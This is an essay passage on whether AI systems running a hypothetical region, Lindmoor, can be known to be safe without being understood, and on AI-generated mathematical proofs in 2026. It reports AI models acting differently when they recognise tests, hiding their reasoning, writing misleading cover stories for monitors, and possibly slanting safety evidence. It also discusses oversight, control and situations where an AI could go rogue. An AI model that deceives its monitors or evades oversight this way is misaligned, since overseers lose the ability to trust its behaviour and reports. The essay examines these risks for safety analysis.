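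For Lindmoor, whether officials can understand a budget before they have to approve it may matter more than whether they can understand it at all. Suppose that any official could master the reasons for one annual budget, but only after three years of study. Deutsch would be right that she could understand it, but she would finish too late to change that budget, which is the problem Wiener saw with fast machines. If a better AI tutor cut the work to three months, officials who received a draft early enough could understand it before they signed.

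The effort required also determines how many people can understand. Schut and colleagues chose players from the top 0.004% because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human chess knowledge could learn ideas beyond it. If Lindmoor's budget were equally hard to understand, perhaps a few dozen specialists would follow it, and everyone else would have to trust them. That would still be a great improvement for the region, where the chain of trust now includes no human who understands the budget.

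People could also ask for decisions that are easier to explain. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* describes Maia, a chess program that predicts the move a human of a given skill would make instead of looking for the strongest one. This makes it useful for teaching. Lindmoor could tell its systems to propose the best budget that officials can master in three months, and to estimate how much better a harder-to-understand budget would be. Voters could then decide whether to give up that difference for a budget their officials understand.

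## Whether safety is possible without understanding

If the better, incomprehensible budget were safe, Lindmoor's voters could reasonably refuse to pay for one their officials understand. The description of Lindmoor assumes it is safe, but residents would have to find that out for themselves, and people disagree about whether they could do so without understanding the systems.

### Three views

On one view, nobody can know that a system is safe without understanding it. A good record shows how the system behaved in past situations, but to predict what it will do in a new one, people need to know why it behaved well. For example, an honest cashier and one who is honest only while the manager is watching have the same record as long as the manager is there. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applies this argument to AI. He writes that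 researchers cannot see the mechanisms inside a model, so they cannot meaningfully predict harmful behavior and struggle to rule it out. Watching a model's behavior is especially poor evidence about deception, because a deceptive model would try to look honest. He compares relying on this evidence to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

Others reply that people can check safety without understanding, because checking a result is often easier than finding it or understanding why it holds. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. He reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding those two factors. Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm them in a few minutes, without learning how he found them. Similarly, doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials have shown that it works,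 although how it works is not fully understood.

Lindmoor may also have been safe when it switched its systems on but not stay safe. The region and what its people want could change without anyone noticing that the systems no longer suit them. The systems change too. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. People in a region that keeps upgrading have reason to share this worry, because the good record comes from models they no longer use.

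### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* at each decision, and that one failure does not make another more likely. The chance that it makes *n* decisions without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean record is therefore surprising if *p* is high. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

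Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, Lindmoor's reviewers, who found no errors in 2,400 cases, could rule out only error rates above one in 800.

A system with no failures in 10,000 trials could still have a failure rate as high as 0.03%. At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions a day would fail 300 times a day.

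| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures at a million decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3 a day |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | about one every 33 days |

The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. The rule gives only what the record cannot exclude.

Lindmoor can collect enough trials to test for ordinary mistakes, because its systems make 240,000 decisions a day. Catastrophes are harder to test for, because the region has had only ten years in which one could happen. By the same reasoning, ten years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above three per decade. To be equally sure that catastrophes happen less than once a century, residents would need 300 years without one.

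A defender of track records could point out that disasters usually follow smaller failures, which are common enough to count. Airlines study near misses for this reason. But smaller failures help predict disasters only when both have the same causes, and someone has to understand the system well enough to know that they do.

The calculation also assumes that future decisions will resemble the trials. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which they did not. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognized one. Researchers then subtracted a direction associated with recognizing tests from the model's internal activity, similar to the directions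 that Schut and colleagues looked for in AlphaZero. The rate rose to roughly 8%, even though this only partly corrected for the model's test recognition. Repeating the original tests a million times would still have led to the wrong conclusion. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) describes an urgent need for better ways to measure the safety of advanced AI.

Some situations are too dangerous to use as tests. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue if it tried. No responsible tester would give a system a real chance to seize control of a power grid just to see what it did. Testers can stage a fake chance, but the result means little if the system can tell the chance is fake.

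### What a proof leaves open

A formal proof can cover situations that no trial has reached. If engineers prove that a program never divides by zero, it will not do so on any run. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that language models are making this kind of software verification feasible at a much larger scale. Nobody needs to follow the proof, because a simple, well-tested program can check every step, as with many of the mathematical proofs of 2026.

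Someone still has to understand the statement that the proof establishes. Suppose a programmer who wants software to sort a list of names proves that its output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name and returns an empty list meets this requirement. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same names as the input. The proof checker cannot detect the omission, because it has no information about what the programmer wanted.

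Someone has to understand the assumptions too. Lindmoor's engineers might prove that no hospital will lose power for more than ten seconds, provided that no more than two transmission lines fail at once. If a storm brought down three lines, the proof would still be valid, but it would no longer guarantee that the hospitals had power.

This still leaves officials with much less to understand. The statement about hospitals fits in one sentence, and an official can judge it without knowing how the grid is scheduled. Proof works less well as the requirement gets longer or vaguer. If it took 3,000 pages to say exactly what a good clinic does, officials would understand the requirement no better than the system it described. And nobody knows how to state, in a form a computer can check, that a budget serves people's interests as they would judge them.

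Lindmoor could instead prove a narrower claim, such as that no budget will ever spend more than the region collects or cut a clinic's funding by more than 5% in a year. Officials could then accept a budget they do not understand, as long as they understand the limits on it. The limits would prevent some disasters, but a budget that stayed within them could still be bad.

### AI that oversees AI

People cannot review 240,000 decisions a day, so the region might have one AI system check another. Residents would then need a reason to trust the checker. A second checker could examine the first, but residents would need a reason to trust that one too, and so on without end.

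More checkers help if they make different mistakes. If one checker misses 1 dangerous decision in 100, and a second misses 1 in 100 of those that remain, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both. But AI systems that learned from similar data may have the same blind spots. If every checker misses the same 1 in 200, adding a hundred more like them won't catch those decisions. This is a realistic concern, because in the study of AI reviewers of scientific papers, the AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped far more than those of human reviewers. Residents would also need to know how often each checker misses something, and they could learn that only from its record.

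People can stop the regress by using a final checker simple enough to understand. They can also plant known errors and count how many the checkers catch, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Or they can have two systems argue until the dispute comes down to one small point that a person can judge. Each method depends on a track record, a proof, or some human understanding, so AI oversight cannot replace all three. But it can greatly reduce how much people need to understand, because a person who understood one good checker would not need to understand the thousand systems it checked.

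Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that an AI agent working inside an organization could in principle slant the evidence about its own safety, or make that evidence too complicated for the person in charge to understand.

### When conditions or aims change

Lindmoor's auditors would notice some kinds of decline quickly. If the error rate rose from 2% to 3%, reviewers who checked 2,400 cases a day would find about 72 errors instead of 48. Chance typically moves the daily count by only about 7, so within a few days they would know that something had changed. They could detect the change without understanding the systems, though they might need to understand them to fix the problem.

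A decline in something nobody measures is more dangerous. The auditors count outages, deaths and money. Suppose the clinics gradually shorten appointments because doing so does not affect survival, and old people who live alone lose one of their few regular conversations. None of the audited figures would get worse. A doctor who understood why the appointments were getting shorter could have predicted the loss before anyone thought to measure it.

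What people want can also change while the systems stay the same. Ten years ago, when residents waited months for operations, they may have cared most about shorter waits. Now that they wait only days, they may care more about a bus to visit their friends. A system that still gives waiting times the same priority would serve them worse each year, even if it made no new mistakes.

Lindmoor could keep retraining its systems on what residents currently want, but each retrained system is partly new, so the old record is weaker evidence about it. If the region leaves its systems alone, their record keeps growing, but their aims go out of date. Testing each new version before it takes over would ease this conflict but slow updates. Understanding would ease it further, because an engineer who knew why the old version was safe could check whether the same reasons still applied to the new one.

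### What the person who signs has to understand

Industries such as rail and nuclear power already use safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It can combine evidence from records, proofs, expert judgment and physical safeguards.

Barrett and colleagues write that a good safety case used to be enough to show that its writers understood the system. That inference is becoming unreliable, because companies are under pressure to decide quickly and AI can write a coherent document that no human understands. Barrett and colleagues now consider a good safety case "necessary but not sufficient" as evidence of understanding, and propose that the decision-maker also write a statement of what she understands.

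The statement covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering. For each of these she has to show that she can do five things:

- trace how the conclusions follow from the evidence;
- explain the argument in her own words;
- predict what would happen if something changed;
- raise plausible objections;
- say how the argument would have to change to support the decision.

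She may rely on experts for parts she cannot reconstruct if she knows what those parts contribute and can say why she trusts the experts. She also lists what she does not understand and whether her decision depends on it. Barrett and colleagues call a gap that does not affect the decision "felicitous ignorance". If the decision depends on the gap, she has to fill it, justify relying on someone else, or decline to decide.

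This proposal lies between the view that safety requires understanding and the view that checking is enough. Lindmoor's finance minister could understand why the budget system cannot do serious harm even if she did not know how it works. She would have to write down that she does not know why the bus route closed, and say whether she needs to know before signing. If a proven limit on cuts kept any single budget from hurting people badly, she could say that she does not need to know for safety reasons.

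Barrett and colleagues tried the method over 12 weeks, with a team of four playing the staff of an imaginary company. The company makes robots that work alongside people, and its chief executive wants to use Google's Gemini 2.5 model to write the robots' software. The team hoped to build on a published Google DeepMind argument that its models were incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, or secretly working against the people in charge. But that argument relied on oversight arrangements inside Google, which a customer does not get with the model. Reviewers also took "severe harm" to mean losses of more than $1 billion, while the imaginary company could tolerate no more than $10 million.

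The team therefore added its own controls on what the AI could do, and changed the company's decision from whether to use the AI to whether to keep investing in controls and evidence. The safety claim would last three months, and switching to a newer model would require fresh validation before the AI could add code to the products again. Some of the 18 objections the team listed remained unresolved, including that the AI might act faster than its overseers could respond and that nobody had derived the safety target of 1 in 10,000.

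In writing the personal statements, team members had to admit that they still did not understand parts of the argument they had built. The team also designed tests of understanding, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether they can tell a manager who understands a safety case from one who has memorized it. Barrett and colleagues also leave open how a chief executive could justify trusting a technology chief who trusts a research head who trusts the safety engineers. They add that the inability to understand a highly advanced AI may itself be worth understanding, and that for some decisions it might be the best reason to refuse.

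### Looking inside the models

Interpretability could make several of these substitutes more reliable. Amodei hoped for something like a brain scan that would very likely find a wide range of faults in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In one experiment he described, a "red team" gave a model a flaw and several "blue teams" worked out what it was, some using interpretability tools. Researchers had found more than 30 million concepts inside one medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei was confident that researchers would have a dependable scan within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI would arrive sooner.

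Nanda and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, have since given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, a goal they said still felt "far out of reach". They now look for partial understanding that solves particular safety problems. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda no longer sees a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change, which Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but now prioritizes work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people may soon learn less from reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has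 found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this practical turn will crowd out understanding. If researchers judge every tool by whether it beats simpler methods that never look inside a model, only work that scores well will survive. The paper also warns that tools for putting a model's internal activity into words can describe thoughts the model never had. Even so, partial understanding of Claude Sonnet 4.5 exposed misaligned behavior that ordinary tests had missed.

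The best current models therefore fall far short of the standard set by those who think safety requires understanding, and some of the people who build them doubt that other safeguards are enough. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They told her that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than humans "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

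These accounts are anonymous, and the people most worried may have been the most willing to talk. Neither company's reply was very reassuring, though. OpenAI said that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company.

Outsiders know less than the staff do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers say they worked only from the report, and that Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, the reviewers did not change their conclusions, and they expect different terms in future.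 But they could assess only whether Anthropic's argument followed from the evidence it had chosen to present. Lindmoor's auditors are in a better position because they collect their own figures.

### Coherent, stable and knowable

A system can, in principle, be both safe and incomprehensible, because whether it harms people depends on what it does, and it can do the right thing when nobody knows why. Aspirin, for example, was just as safe before scientists explained how it works.

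Whether a system can stay safe without anyone understanding it depends on what it is for. People will want the same thing from a power grid in thirty years as they do now, and everyone can tell when it fails. A grid that no one understood could therefore stay safe for a long time if engineers kept testing it and could run it by hand. A budget, however, has to change as people's wants change, and much of the harm it could do would not appear in any figure. If no one understood it, a budget could stop serving people well long before they noticed.

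Knowing that the system is safe is harder still. Lindmoor's residents have ten good years, honest auditors and perhaps some proofs, so they can know that their clinics do better than the old ones did and that certain limits will hold. But they cannot rule out a catastrophe, especially if their systems might behave differently once they had a real opportunity to do harm.

People do not know that governments run by humans are safe either, and history gives them plenty of reasons for doubt. A region with frequent blackouts and months-long waits for surgery might sensibly take a chance on AI systems it did not understand. The risk would be greater if the same systems ran the grid, the clinics and the budget, because one hidden fault could affect all three at once. It would also grow each time someone who could take back the work retired.

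## Mathematics in 2026: results proved before they were understood

For much of 2026, mathematicians were in a position like that of Lindmoor's officials, because AI systems gave them results they could confirm but not yet explain. They have since come to understand some of them, and have argued publicly about how much it would matter if they never understood the rest.

### The unit distance problem

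In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of one unit, nearly every point has four neighbors at that distance, which makes about 2*n* pairs. A distance of √65 occurs more often in the grid. Nearly every point has 16 others at that distance, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes one unit therefore gives about 8*n* pairs.

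Larger grids do better still, but only slowly. The number of pairs grows like *n* raised to a power slightly above 1, and that power falls toward 1 as *n* increases. Erdős conjectured that this is true of even the best arrangements, and most experts believed him. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed number ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large arrangements with at least *n* to the power 1 + ε pairs.

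In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain the construction. Each point of Erdős's grid corresponds to a number in a simple number system. Erdős let the grid grow within that system, whereas the model kept the size of the region fixed and moved to larger and larger number systems. These contain more and more numbers of absolute value 1. Adding one of these numbers to a point moves it by one unit, so each creates unit distances throughout the arrangement.

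If *f* measures the size of the number system, the arrangement has at most *A*ᶠ points and at least *B*ᶠ/2 pairs, where *A* and *B* do not depend on *f*. The number of pairs is therefore at least half of *n* to the power (log *B*)/(log *A*). If *B* is larger than *A*, this power is above 1, and it stays the same however large the arrangement becomes because it does not depend on *f*. The hard part is finding number systems that make *B* large enough, and the model found them in a theory that number theorists had developed for other purposes.

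### What nine mathematicians added

The model's proof was already correct, but *Remarks*, a paper by nine mathematicians that appeared on the day of the announcement, made it easier to understand. The model used many prime numbers at once and had to balance several quantities against each other. After reading the proof, Will Sawin saw that a single prime was enough. The simplified argument takes a few pages and requires only a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory. *Remarks* also traces the proof's ideas to earlier papers that the model had not properly cited.

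Sawin also explained why people had missed the construction. The natural way to improve on Erdős's grid is to try one larger number system, but every such system gives the same bound Erdős found, so nothing suggests that a sequence of them would do better. Most people also weren't looking for a counterexample. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Jacob Tsimerman had tried, but found number systems of growing size "a very scary dynamic".

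The mathematicians could then answer "what if" questions that the original proof left open. Sawin showed that the method runs into serious obstacles in three dimensions, and also when the question is how few different distances *n* points can have. The exponent in the simplified proof was only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, reports that Sawin soon found a construction with an exponent of 1.014114. Nobody has ruled out an exponent as high as 4/3.

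Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, asked whether the disproof had taught mathematicians anything new about geometry, and answered with "a moderated yes". Number theory turned out to be more relevant to such problems than people had suspected, but the disproof introduced none of the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed.

Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. He thought the list for the unit distance disproof was fairly short. It might begin with "look for a counterexample" and later suggest number systems of increasing size. By this measure, a proof can be easy to explain to people even if it is far beyond what they had found on their own. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the same experts would have found the counterexample themselves if someone had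 gathered them a month earlier to look for one.

A full computer check was harder than a human one. Park describes a failed attempt to translate this proof into Lean, in which empty placeholders passed the check. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a successful version in 14,831 lines, which assumes two older theorems without checking their proofs. The team compared its statements of those theorems with the published sources by hand. A separate version by the system Aleph Prover has about 33,000 lines and relies on the same two theorems. People therefore understood this proof before any of these computer checks covered all of it.

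### A counterexample explained in a day

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which are formulas that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The conjecture was that if such a map never gives the same output for two inputs near each other, the whole map is reversible. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables that came from work with the company's model Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed it with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

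A person can also confirm it with some algebra. The map sends three different inputs to the same output. Nobody could see from the formulas why such a map should exist. A typical polynomial of its kind has 120 adjustable coefficients, but 1,329 unwanted terms had to cancel.

Terence Tao, another Fields medalist, published an explanation the next day in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) can arise in three ways, because any of its three factors could have been the linear polynomial, so multiplication can't be reversed from the cubic alone. But once Tao has fixed the scale of the two polynomials, someone who knows the linear one approximately can recover both exactly. Multiplication is therefore locally reversible, as the counterexample requires.

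Tao still had to turn the collection of polynomial pairs into ordinary three-dimensional space, so he took a slice of the collection. Only one of the three kinds of slice works. Tao could verify this by calculation but had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. Even so, a reader of his post can say why three inputs share an output and which step remains mysterious. Tao built on explanations that others had already found, and he used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and check calculations.

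### The October results and the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI released 377 results on October 6. The most prominent concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. A simple formula estimates how many primes there are below any number *x*, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of *x*. OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which allows larger errors but still keeps them below *x* raised to a fixed exponent less than 1.

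Number theorists had worked through the proof by October 19, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). They had expected such a proof to need new concepts, but it combined ideas they already knew. It probably helped that the proof relied partly on techniques developed by Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, who were among those studying it. Mathematicians had not worked through other recent AI proofs in the same way, and they do not have enough time to do so for all of them. If each of the 377 results needed nine experts, as the unit distance disproof did, that would be nearly 3,400 assignments.

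On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written.

Checking that the proof was correct took one day. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined carefully. Volunteers report in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that dozens of people compiled the code successfully and that two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement. Several different checkers then accepted the proof. Formal proofs that assume only standard set theory show that two of these checkers cannot accept a false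 proof.

Understanding the proof will take much longer. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean (McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). Alpöge said a written version would be 60,000 pages long, after first joking that it would exceed 250,000 (Landymore, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). At 20 pages every working day, reading it would take about 12 years.

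But the proof may get much shorter. Alpöge expects that most of it is unnecessary, and he has outlined its main idea, which he describes as descending from an argument that already worked in a simpler setting. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years. People are keen to start, and on December 1 hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about the proof, as Plus Maths reports in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

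| Result | Announced | What people understood | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof | May 20 | All of it, in a simpler form | Same day |
| Jacobian counterexample | July 20 | All but one step | Next day |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | October 6 | How it combines known ideas | Within 13 days |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 20 | The main idea, in outline | Full explanation still to come |

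People understood the first three quickly because the arguments were short or used familiar ideas. These are famous results that attracted the best experts, so we can't infer much from them about how long people would take to understand an ordinary one.

AI can also help to produce proofs that people can read from the start. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a proof about the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and two colleagues had written it with heavy AI assistance, in both a readable version and a Lean version. A readable proof can still be wrong. Torres describes a 940-page proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, that appeared the same day. Within hours,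 readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

### The four color theorem and Thurston

Mathematicians had met a similar problem 50 years earlier. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries have different colors. They listed nearly 2,000 patterns, at least one of which must appear in every map. A computer then showed that any map containing one of these patterns could be colored with four colors if a certain smaller map could. There could therefore be no smallest map that needed five colors.

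People could follow this strategy but could not check all the computer's work by hand. Later mathematicians cut the list to 633 patterns and verified the whole proof in a proof assistant. This made the theorem more certain, but the long list of cases was no more enlightening. Some mathematicians care most about certainty. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says he values the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability" in support of science and civilization.

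The geometer William Thurston disagreed in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought the dispute over the four color theorem had little to do with whether the proof was correct, and that people wanted to understand why the theorem was true as well as know that it was. Thurston held that the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one way to do this.

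Early in his career, Thurston quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the subject because they had heard he was "cleaning it out". Thurston believed plenty remained to be done, but his papers were hard for outsiders to learn from. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his way of thinking, and many more people joined in.

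Tao feared that AI could have a similar effect on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In a post of September 3, Tao (2026) pointed out that an answer would hardly change weather forecasting. Much of the problem's value lay in the new ideas people would develop while trying to solve it. An AI-generated solution might settle the question in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

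OpenAI announced a solution five days later. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, report that the announcement set off arguments about credit and about whether mathematics might soon be "solved", as people say of chess. The accompanying Lean proof does not match the written argument, according to a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that Torres summarizes. Someone who studied the written version would not learn the argument that the computer checked. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result in November, again with a great deal of help from AI.

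### Declarations and replies

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) appeared in June, before most of these results. It describes a proof as giving the highest degree of certainty and showing why its conclusion is true. It warns that researchers may choose questions because AI can answer them, and that automation may permanently destroy some of the broader understanding of the field. Among other measures, it asks mathematical organizations to consider requiring human descriptions of the central arguments in automated proofs. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

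In September Tao and 24 other Fields medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because people could rarely do it without new insight. Others then simplified and taught that insight until students could learn it. AI can now supply the solution without these later steps. They add that supervisors often choose problems mainly to develop a student's skills, and the student doesn't develop them if a machine solves the problem first. They also think AI could improve the study of mathematics if the people who control it make the right choices.

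In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), published by Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding but says that what counts as understanding has always changed. He argues that mathematicians already use theorems they don't fully understand. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, covers thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. In his view, a machine-checked theorem would be just another tool for mathematicians. He also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", since nature is full of things people don't fully understand, and mathematical truths can be useful whether or not anyone grasps them. Finding longitude once took great ingenuity, he says, but nobody misses the difficulty now that satellites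 do it.

The comparison with longitude works for people who only want the answer. An engineer who needs a theorem to design a code may not care why it is true, just as a sailor may not care how a satellite finds his position. The comparison works less well for people who valued the problem for the ideas that solving it would produce. The classification of finite simple groups is a better precedent, but different people wrote and understood different parts of that proof, while nobody has yet understood most of the 17 million lines.

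M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medalists that understanding matters more than results, but he was "completely dissatisfied" with their declaration. In his view, companies were never likely to share mathematicians' aims. Universities and journals have rewarded people for the number of papers they publish for decades, so he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing what those institutions reward. He thinks 25 of the most honored people in the field wasted a chance to demand changes to that system. He also questions the assumption that AI will become excellent at proving theorems but remain poor at explaining them.

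Tao has proposed a change of the kind Doğan wants. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao said mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for digesting proofs, which includes explaining them and finding each result's "right proof rather than its first proof". The evidence on Doğan's second point is mixed so far. Tao found a chatbot useful for understanding the Jacobian counterexample, but Alpöge said he could not produce a readable version of the Riemann proof.

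In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but does not accept that understanding is every mathematician's main goal. Some solve problems in order to understand, and others seek understanding because it helps them solve problems. Gowers thinks the field has benefited from having both, and he didn't want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. His own research group had tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how humans find proofs. Language models then succeeded without those insights, but he still thinks the question of how humans find proofs is worth answering.

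Gowers also accepts that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to another cube, and that the same holds for every higher power. He started with cubes, wrote down the differences between successive ones, then the differences between those, and found a pattern. When he later studied successive differences, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise. He did not know that Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. A solved problem can therefore still teach someone who tries it before looking up the answer. It is harder to say how many people will spend years on a problem when they know that a machine could solve it within hours.

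### From theorems to budgets

Lindmoor's officials had no checks as good as those for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had agreed on how to state the hypothesis long before anyone proved it, and computers could test every step of the proof. People have not agreed in the same way on what makes a good budget.

A theorem also governs no one, so no passenger loses a bus service if number theorists take ten years to understand the Riemann proof. The theorem will be the same when they finish, but Lindmoor will have had ten more budgets. Any valid proof shows that the theorem is true, so mathematicians are free to find a better reason than Claude's, whereas a passenger who appeals a decision needs the reason that led to it.

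Some of what happened in mathematics could happen in Lindmoor, however. Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof as soon as it passed checks they trusted, and most people would probably accept a budget just as readily from a system with a good record. How soon mathematicians understood each result depended on whether experts already knew the mathematics it used and had time to study it. Those experts had trained on problems that no machine could solve for them. A region that wanted to understand its budgets would need transport planners and economists with comparable experience and have to keep paying for their training, as Park argues the United States should do for mathematicians.

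Lindmoor could also give its experts the job that Tao wants mathematicians to value more. A team could study last year's budget and look for the shortest account that would let other planners predict its main choices. The account would come too late for passengers on the closed route, but if the system's reasons changed slowly, it might help officials question the next budget before signing it.

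## What human agency requires people to understand

Even if Lindmoor's officials learned enough to question a budget, its residents might still understand very little of it. Whether that would reduce their agency depends on what they are trying to do, because setting an aim, getting what they want and correcting a mistake require different kinds of understanding. People can also leave much of the work to others.

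### Five parts of agency

Suppose a passenger used the closed bus route to visit her brother on Sundays. Her aim was to stay close to him. She foresaw that the bus would get her there by noon, chose it over a taxi, and switched to an earlier bus after missing lunch twice. When she forgot his birthday, she had to answer for it. She could do all of this without knowing how a bus engine works.

| Part of agency | What she has to understand | What she can delegate |
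|---|---|---|
| Forming aims | What is possible, what it would cost and why she wants it | Finding possibilities and working out their details |
| Foreseeing results | What would change for her and for people she cares about | The forecast, if she has good reason to trust it |
| Choosing | How the options differ in ways that matter to her | Detailed comparison, and routine choices she can take back |
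| Correcting course | What she wanted, whether she is getting it and what she could change | Monitoring, diagnosis and repair |
| Answering for what she did | What she decided, why, and what she could have known | Collecting the records |

People can delegate a great deal without losing agency. Someone who hires an accountant to make financial forecasts still decides when to retire. Answering for a decision is harder to delegate. If a woman owes her brother an apology for a decision she made, an assistant can find the records and even draft the apology, but her brother wants to hear it from her.

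The parts also depend on one another. Lindmoor's finance minister can refuse a budget, but she cannot foresee what a different one would do, so she could not justify the change to anyone it hurt. Residents keep most of their agency in their private lives but have much less over the public decisions that shape those lives.

### Control measured in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a way to measure control. They wanted a single quantity to explain why a bacterium does better with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher status and a person with more money. They suggested that each then has more options. They defined an agent's empowerment as the largest amount of information that can flow from its actions to what it later perceives.

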